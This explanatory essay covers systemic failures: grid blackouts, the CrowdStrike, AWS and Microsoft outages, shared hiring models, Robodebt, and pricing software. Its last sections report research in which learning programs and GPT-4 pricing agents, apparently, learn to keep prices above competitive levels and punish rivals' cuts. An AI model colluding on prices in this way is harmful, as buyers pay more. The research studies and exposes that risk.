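The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly that there is little time or slack to recover. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. He also warned that extra safety devices can add new interactions.

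The Spanish blackout fits this description well. Operators' efforts to damp one disturbance made another more likely, and relays that protected some plants raised the voltage at others. The 2003 blackout in Ohio fits less well. Perrow himself classified power grids as tightly coupled but fairly linear, meaning that their failures follow a sequence engineers can anticipate. The N−1 rule exists because engineers do anticipate such failures, and the line failure and subsequent overloads in 2003 were the kind of events it describes.

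A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts answered Perrow by studying organisations that did dangerous, tightly coupled work with very few serious accidents. They observed air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and an electric utility. These high-reliability organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work and encouraged them to report their own mistakes. In an emergency, authority shifted to whoever knew most about the problem, so a junior sailor could stop a landing. Emery Roe and Paul Schulman later reported in *High Reliability Management* (2008) that control room staff at California's grid operator used similar habits and a good deal of improvisation to keep the grid running through the state's 2000–2001 electricity crisis.

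Much of the evidence from 2003 favours this side. The Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by the North American industry's reliability council, found several failings already identified after earlier blackouts, such as poor control of trees and inadequate operator training. Because the blackout repeated known mistakes, it is hard to describe as an unforeseeable interaction.

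Perrow's supporters can reply that organisations often fail to learn, which is part of the problem. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons, which had an excellent public record. He found near misses and officials who had reasons to play them down, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. The Berkeley group had also chosen organisations for their good records, so its studies cannot show how often other organisations with the same habits have accidents. A weakness of Perrow's theory is that there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling beforehand, which makes it easy to call a system too complex once it has failed.

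The disagreement is partly about different stages of an accident. Perrow is persuasive about the last minutes, when no control room could have kept up with the relays in either blackout. The Berkeley findings apply better to the hours and years before, when people could have cut back trees, tested alarms or checked relay settings. But those findings come mostly from organisations with a single chain of command, whereas a grid's relays belong to many owners. UKERC reports that Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants as a problem. It was waiting for regulators to approve new rules when the 2025 blackout happened.

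## Outages of shared software and cloud services, 2024 to 2026

The relays that spread the blackouts of 2003 and 2025 belonged to many owners, who set them separately. A supplier of shared software can change the behaviour of millions of computers at once, and thousands of organisations rent cloud computing from the same few data centres. Customers accept this dependence largely because a big supplier can afford better equipment and more specialists than they can.

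Suppose two neighbouring hospitals each run their own records system, and each system is down for 20 hours a year at unrelated times. Both are down together for less than three minutes a year on average, so when one is down, patients can nearly always go to the other. Then both hospitals move to the same supplier, whose service is down for only 5 hours a year. Each hospital's downtime falls by 75%, but both are now down together for 5 hours a year, over 100 times as long as before. Each manager made a sensible choice for their own hospital, and only someone looking at both would notice that they are down together for longer.

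### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, the monitoring program, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike designed the second kind, data files with rules for spotting new attack techniques, to respond quickly to new threats. These files had no staged release, and customers could not delay them.

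The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with those fields. This did no harm at first, because the company's tests and the first four rules it sent out had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value.

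At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules in Channel File 291. One of them specified what the 21st value had to match. The program that checked new rules approved it because it was also written for 21 values. Sensors then tried to read a 21st value past the end of a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices and directed customers to instructions for repairing them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of sensors were online again.

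Those 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they were concentrated in large organisations. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated direct losses among the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The update affected a quarter of these companies, including all six airlines, which lost about $860 million. The 130 manufacturers lost only $36 million in total. The share of all Windows computers affected was therefore a poor measure of how exposed a particular industry was.

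The $5.4 billion total is a rough estimate. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, published it five days after the event, and it omits smaller companies and those outside the United States. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10% to 20% of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Another firm, CyberCube, estimated insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

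### The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions. The outage began with a database service called DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the numeric addresses of working machines. These machines change constantly, so AWS had automated the address updates.

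AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the automation failed. A program called the Planner regularly drew up new lists of addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. AWS ran three copies so that updates would continue if one failed.

Suppose the lists are numbered. The first Enactor picked up list 100, confirmed that it was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many more lists. A second Enactor applied list 150 and began deleting lists that were long out of date. At that moment, the first Enactor replaced list 150 with list 100 without repeating its earlier check. The second Enactor then deleted list 100, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying a new list, so engineers had to repair the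 system by hand.

The collision required at least two Enactors, so it fits Perrow's warning that extra safety devices can add new interactions.

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers had restored them by 2:25 a.m. Most services took nearly 12 hours longer to recover, because the first failure had overloaded other systems.

| Pacific time | Main failure | Reason |
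|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Programs could not connect to DynamoDB | Its address record was empty |
| 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Customers could not start new virtual servers | The system that manages physical machines was overloaded |
| 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | New servers started without a working network connection | Network settings were stuck in a backlog |
| 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Some connections through load balancers failed | Automatic checks removed working servers |

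The overload in the second row was a form of feedback. Before AWS can start a virtual server on a physical machine, a management system must hold a current "lease" on that machine. Keeping leases current depended on DynamoDB, so they ran out overnight, and the system then tried to renew them all at once. If, for example, it could process 1,000 requests a minute and each request expired after five minutes, it would complete the first 5,000 in a queue of 20,000 and reach the rest too late. Each expired request would go back into the queue, keeping the system busy without making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited new requests and restarted the management system's computers, which cleared the queues.

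Load balancers spread traffic across servers and stop using any that fail a regular health check. That morning they checked new servers before the servers' network settings had arrived, so healthy servers alternated between failing and passing. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took more working capacity out of service. Like the relay at Sammis-Star in 2003, the failover responded to a reading that looked like a fault. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off the failover at 9:36 a.m.

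Outside Amazon, the messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

### Seven outages in a week in November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the US air traffic network, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the US National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The explanations that emerged were mostly different and mundane. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that the US transportation secretary attributed the grounding of flights to a faulty router during routine maintenance.

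How surprising seven failures in a week are depends on the normal rate, which nobody has established. If outages of this size happen independently and average one a week, a calendar week with seven or more should occur about once in 230 years; if they average two a week, it should occur about once in four years. News coverage also affects the count, because reporters are more likely to notice a hotel company's login problems when outages are already in the headlines. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the cluster itself set off panic buying.

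Even without a common fault, the same pressure to patch software quickly could have contributed to the outages. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. His explanation covers only one of the seven outages, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. But when many organisations have to patch the same software in the same few weeks, their separate mistakes will tend to happen around the same time.

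The Microsoft outage is the best documented of the seven. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden defect that made some email gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company had introduced the defect in July. The defect did no visible damage until three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that capacity was down 14%, which would leave each remaining server with about 16% more work. As servers failed, the service automatically sent their traffic to others, much as power shifts to other lines when one trips. More than 80%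 of the affected gateway servers stopped responding.

### The argument over software monoculture

Security specialists were debating the dangers of shared software long before these outages. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Windows threatened national security. Windows then made up about 94% of US sales of PC operating systems, and worms such as Slammer could spread rapidly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

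Geer and colleagues' central distinction is between redundancy and diversity. A second copy of a system protects against random faults, such as a broken disk, but an attack that works on one copy also works on the other. Protecting against such an attack requires a different system. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. The trade association that published their work had long campaigned against Microsoft, though it described the conclusions as the authors' own.

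In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money. He pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft because this makes buying, operating and maintaining them cheaper, even though a design defect could then ground the whole fleet. An organisation with several operating systems would also have to write its own applications for each of them.

Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, later raised doubts himself in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). He noted that computers with the same operating system still differ in settings, networks and protective software. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also argued that one system managed by experts is safer than two managed by people who know each less well, and that two systems add very little diversity. A network with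 two kinds of computer may be easier to break into, because an attacker can choose the weaker kind.

That last objection applies much more to attacks than to accidents. Suppose an operating system has a 1% chance each year of an accidental fault that disables every computer running it. An industry that uses only that system has a 1% chance each year of losing all its computers. If it divides them equally between two such systems with independent faults, it has about a 2% chance of losing half of them, but only a 0.01% chance of losing them all. The average loss is the same in both cases, so diversity is worth paying for mainly where half a service is much better than none.

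The CrowdStrike outage partly supports both sides. Mac and Linux computers kept working, as Geer and colleagues would have predicted, and so did more than 99% of Windows computers, as Schneier's first point suggests. But the protective software that Schneier counted as a source of variety was the common cause of the failures, and a limit that applied only to operating systems would not have covered it.

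The AWS outage shows that redundancy can sometimes be enough. AWS turned off the Planner and Enactor worldwide afterwards, which suggests that other regions had the same flaw. The other regions kept working because the flaw caused trouble only when two programs interfered with each other at a particular moment, which happened in only one region. A second region with the same software can protect a customer against a fault that depends on rare timing, but not against a bad file that every region receives.

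### Staged release and independent fallbacks

Staged release means sending an update to a small group of computers first and checking for problems before sending it to more. It would almost certainly have limited the CrowdStrike outage, because computers crashed soon after receiving the update. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged release for this type of update and lets customers choose when to receive it.

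Waiting an hour or even a week between stages of a release would not reveal a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. CrowdStrike released the February version of its sensor in stages, but the mismatch between 20 and 21 values went unnoticed because nothing had yet triggered it. Microsoft's defect likewise did no visible harm for about four months. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that newer servers were more vulnerable than those in the test labs.

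Waiting for a patch also creates a security risk. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Organisations that receive the patch last could therefore be easier to attack once the first group has it. For an urgent fix, hour-long stages may be a better compromise than week-long ones.

The evidence that independent fallbacks help comes mainly from AWS's account of its own outage. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. Virtual servers that were already running also stayed healthy. Many of the failures involved actions attempted during the outage, such as starting a server or signing in, so a fallback that is already running is probably safer than one that has to be started in an emergency.

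Some fallbacks failed because they were not really independent. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but an account-information system then returned invalid responses, which locked customers out. The designers had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to return invalid responses. Some customers also could not sign in to AWS's management website, even for regions that were working normally.

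Fallbacks also need spare capacity. The Teams traffic that helped overload Microsoft's email gateways came from a failover, and a cloud region could be overloaded the same way if thousands of customers moved to it at once. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover. That limit might have contained part of AWS's outage, but it had not been tested in a real failure when AWS published the plan.

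After the AWS outage, engineers discussed using several regions or leaving the public cloud. If the two hospitals left their shared supplier, each would again lose 20 hours a year. They could instead keep the supplier and each maintain a separate fallback, such as a local copy of essential records. If each fallback works nine times out of ten, and their failures are unrelated, both hospitals would be without records at the same time for about three minutes a year, roughly the same as before they shared a supplier. If both fallbacks require staff to sign in through that supplier, both hospitals would still be without records for 5 hours a year.

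## Screening software in hiring and welfare

When screening software turns away a good applicant, usually nobody notices. The employer never finds out how well that person would have done the job, and the applicant seldom learns the reason. The harm builds up person by person, without a single visible failure to investigate, such as a shared email outage that users notice within minutes.

Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, 384 applicants are wrongly rejected by one employer, 96 by two, and only 8 (0.8%) by all three. If the employers share one model that judges each applicant the same way every time, 200 applicants (20%) are wrongly rejected by all three and the other 800 by none. The employers make 600 wrong rejections in both cases, and each would measure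 the same 20% error rate in its own tests.

### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

When employers in a market share one model, researchers call the market an algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether such a monoculture could also hurt the employers. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm uses either its own recruiter's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

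As an example of what can go wrong, suppose there are three candidates, two equally good and one bad. A recruiter ranks the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The algorithm never ranks him first, and ranks him second 56% of the time and last 44%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring him.

| The firm's choice | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
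|---|---|---|
| Own recruiter | 26% | 30% |
| Algorithm | 11% | 28% |

If each firm uses its own recruiter, the firm that chooses first hires the bad candidate 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second firm's recruiter prefers him to the remaining good candidate 40% of the time, so that firm hires him 32% of the time overall. The average for the two firms is 26%. If both firms use the algorithm's list, the first firm never hires him but the second does 56% of the time, for an average of 28%.

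Each firm lowers its own risk by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore use it, and both end up with a 28% risk instead of 26%. The firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice, which is where the algorithm makes its mistakes, whereas a separate recruiter would have assessed the candidates independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of recruiter accuracy, provided the rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The result requires no bug or sudden change in the economy. But the conditions do not always hold. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list makes no difference. Under another,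 with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's list than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

The loss to employers also looks small. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed a case with three firms and four candidates in which the average hire was worth 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another case, the loss was about 4%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when firms choose their sources of advice in their own interest, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choices. This assumes that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) adds that results can improve drastically if firms respond strategically to the shared list instead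 of just following it. Monoculture is probably a greater risk to applicants than to employers.

### Whether rejections really coincide

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of the effect on applicants. It is the share of people whom every decision-maker fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the example of the three employers, the ratio is 1 for independent mistakes and 25 (20% divided by 0.8%) for a shared model.

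They then tested whether sharing training data or a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, raises this ratio. Using German credit records and US census data, they trained some sets of models on the same examples and others on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often, although error rates were nearly identical across the two approaches. The results for foundation models were mixed. In image tests, classifiers built on a shared foundation model were less alike in their failures than classifiers trained from scratch. The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss people whom every model fails.

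In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measured how often commercial systems fail on the same cases when recognising spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, three companies' systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Improving one system did little to reduce these shared failures. On average, cases that the other two systems also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct.

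Some of this overlap arises because certain cases are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the overlap only if about a quarter of cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. They considered this extreme but could not test other explanations because the companies disclose so little about their systems.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The correlation floor could therefore rise as models improve, even as each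 model's error rate falls.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers each picked a quarter of applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

The random benchmark exaggerates the problem, though. The simulated employers were all filling the same job, so 20 perfect recruiters would all have picked the same quarter of applicants and left the other 75% without an interview. A high exclusion rate alone doesn't show whether the models make the same mistakes or agree about who is qualified.

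Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) partly separated these explanations in *Monocultural Biases*. They gave ten open models pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations and varied the name and graduation date of one candidate to signal race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. Models choosing at random would exclude about 1% of candidates, and models in perfect agreement would exclude about half. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and 17.3% after it.

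Most of that increase came from agreement about things other than race, sex and age, probably skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates. The models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. This difference is better evidence of a shared mistake than the overall rate, because candidates of different ages had the same qualifications apart from the graduation date. But the models were fairly small and judged short structured profiles instead of full résumés, so the figures may not apply to the products employers buy.

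### Fixed numbers of jobs and biased recruiters

Raghavan has since co-written one of the most thorough replies to these worries, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026), which points out that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 1,000 people apply for 900 jobs, 100 will be left without one whichever software the employers use, because an employer that loses its first choice goes further down its list. In the three-employer example, independent mistakes leave fewer people with nothing only because the employers can accept any number of applicants.

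Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of this reply. In a market of 60 applicants and 30 employers with one vacancy each, applicants who found work got employers they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the favoured candidates could choose among several offers. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model. This smaller advantage is fairer to people with little time to apply, but it also means that someone whom the model underrates gains little by continuing to apply.

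Even when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model can change who is left without one. If it marks down older applicants, more of the 100 people without jobs will be older, and the same people may be left out again next year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience, and that a bias is easier to find in one ranking than in the combined effect of many. They are more worried that a shared system will stop exploring. If it ranks someone low and no employer hires them, it gets no data that could show the ranking was wrong.

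Another reply is that human recruiters are also biased, often in the same ways as each other. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. In medicine, Toups and colleagues found that two dermatologists judging images of skin lesions were both right or both wrong more often than two AI models were. A fair comparison would therefore be between a shared model and people whose mistakes already overlap.

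That comparison makes the effect much smaller. The three employers might have human recruiters who share a prejudice against 10% of the good applicants and reject them all. If the recruiters make their other mistakes independently, and each still rejects 20% of good applicants in total, all three employers would reject about 10.1% of them. Switching to a shared model with a 20% error rate would roughly double that share, instead of multiplying it by 25. A shared model with an error rate below 10% would shut out fewer good applicants than the recruiters did.

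Human bias varies widely between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite a large study by Kline and others in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who meets a prejudiced recruiter at one firm therefore has a reasonable chance of being treated more fairly at the next. The case against a shared model is strongest where recruiters disagree and the model is only slightly more accurate than they are. Nobody has yet measured how often real recruiters and the screening products that replace them reject the same people.

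### The case against Workday

A US lawsuit may produce some of that evidence. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge later let claims under Californian law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

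On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and refuse the wider class actions that the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday argues that the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, and that it made none of the hiring decisions. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the members of the age group.

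These arguments are partly about whether different employers' rejections were correlated. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. If most of them kept similar settings, one flaw could have led many employers to reject the same applicant. If most switched the features off or set them up differently, their rejections may have had little in common. Neither the number of customers nor a single applicant's rejections can show which happened. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on breaking up the group.

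Mills also reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law gives each employer a reason to check its own software, but no reason to find out whether its rivals reject the same people.

### Robodebt

A person wrongly refused welfare cannot turn to a competing agency, as a rejected job applicant can turn to another employer. The refusal also does not free a place for someone else, so the argument about fixed numbers of jobs does not apply to welfare.

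From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to identify people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the recorded earnings evenly across the fortnights. If the result did not match what the person had reported, the government asked them to explain the difference. If they could not produce evidence such as old payslips, it treated the average as their actual income.

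In a simplified example, a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her A$13,000 of earnings averages A$500 a fortnight over the whole year, and at that income she would have been entitled to only A$300 a fortnight in benefit. The scheme therefore bills her A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600, although she owes nothing. The same calculation gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year. The errors mainly affected people with casual or seasonal work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

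The harm here simply added up. One rule produced many separate debts, any one of which could look like an ordinary paperwork dispute, and no debt led to another. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,100, a serious sum for someone on a low income but too little to justify most lawyers' fees.

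The harm was also more than financial. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard evidence from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The welfare system as a whole kept working, and benefits continued to reach people throughout. But debt recovery failed for the group it targeted most, people with irregular earnings, because they could not count on a correct decision about what they owed.

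Hacker and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act overlooks the systemic risk of large-scale discrimination because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced general-purpose models. Such a definition would also miss a scheme like Robodebt, which needed only simple division and was dangerous because its rule covered so many people and was so hard to challenge.

The Royal Commission's account shows why correction took so long. In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with social security law, but the scheme went ahead. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an averaged debt had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, which would have brought the question before a higher body, and the tribunal did not publish decisions made at that level. The ruling cancelled one person's debt but left the method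 in place for everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the draft advice finalised.

Changing the averaging rule would have corrected every case, but Australia's appeals system treated the debts as thousands of unrelated mistakes, and the people who could see the connection worked for the departments running the scheme. The rule itself came before a court only through a test case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay an averaged debt. She won in November 2019, when the government conceded that the debt was invalid. It had stopped relying on averaging alone a few days earlier, nearly five years after its own lawyers' first warning. Repayments began in 2020, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

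## Pricing software and small overcharges to many buyers

People who received a Robodebt notice could see how much the government was demanding. An overcharge of a few dollars on a month's rent or a tank of petrol is much harder to notice, because buyers seldom know what a competitive price would have been. A seller that overcharges alone usually loses customers to cheaper rivals, so software can raise prices across a market only if several sellers' prices rise together.

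Competition law mainly targets sellers who explicitly agree to raise prices. Pricing programs can raise prices without such an agreement. Competing sellers may use recommendations from one program that has access to all their private data, or each may run its own program that learns by trial and error that high prices are profitable.

### A shared adviser for landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest US supplier of commercial software for setting apartment rents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two RealPage products collected landlords' confidential records of applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used them to recommend rents to competing landlords.

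The software also allegedly calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' data, and would recommend rents above the ceiling but never below the floor. Suppose the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling $1,800, and demand would justify a rent of $1,300 in a weak month and $1,900 in a strong one. Without the limits, the average rent is $1,600. If the software enforces only the floor, the average is $1,650. A landlord who was the only one refusing to go below $1,400 would have more empty apartments in weak months, but tenants have fewer cheaper places to go if neighbouring landlords use the same software.

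### Programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether separate programs could learn to keep prices high without sharing any private data. In the main simulation, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each firm chooses one of 15 prices in every period. The competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more that period by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92.

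Each firm used a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of scores. Each row stands for the two prices charged in the previous period, and each column for a price the firm could charge now, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 scores. A score estimates the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the score it has just used:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

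The learning rate α was 0.15, and δ was 0.95, so profit one period later counted for 5% less. At first the programs chose prices at random. They gradually switched to the price with the highest score, and after a million periods they chose at random less than 2% of the time. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions. A session normally ended once neither program's preferred choices had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers did not instruct the programs to cooperate, and the programs could not communicate.

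On average, the firms gained 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would make over competing firms. To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to lower its price for a single period, then let both choose freely. The table shows a typical response when both had settled on 1.78, 21% above the competitive price. The profits follow from the model's demand formula.

| Period | Price of the firm that cut | Rival's price | Profit of the firm that cut (100 = before) |
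|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 100 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 110 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.55 | 79 |

In most cases, prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The firm that cut its price gained about 10% for one period, then lost more than that while the rival kept its price low. This response, which economists call punishment, made more than 95% of price cuts unprofitable.

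Further tests support this explanation. When the programs could not remember past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, most of the extra profit disappeared. It also shrank when they gave little weight to future profit. Adding competitors reduced the extra profit but did not eliminate it. The programs earned 64% of the possible extra profit with three firms and 56% with four.

### Whether the learning is too slow to matter

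With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is about eight years if firms change prices every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they change them once a day. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that trading programs could interact millions of times within days.

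Firms could also train their programs in a simulation before using them. However, when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the share of extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to slightly below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Without further learning, the programs may not cooperate at all. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports that programs from separate but otherwise identical training sessions returned to competitive prices, on average, when paired with learning switched off. Each program had apparently learned to cooperate only with its training partner, so two firms that trained their programs privately would probably not start with high prices.

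Faster methods weaken the objection about time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices much sooner in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. It is unclear how well the Q-learning results apply to real firms, because *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the research, found little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

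Researchers also disagree about whether all such high prices are collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes "genuine" collusion, which depends on rewards and punishments, from "spurious" collusion, in which programs fail to learn that undercutting would be profitable. Buyers overpay in both cases, but spurious collusion is less likely to last because a better program could profit from a rival's failure to learn.

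### Language models as pricing agents

A language model does not need long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in almost the same simulated market. In each of 300 periods, a separate agent for each firm saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous period. If each firm set one price a day, 300 periods would take less than ten months.

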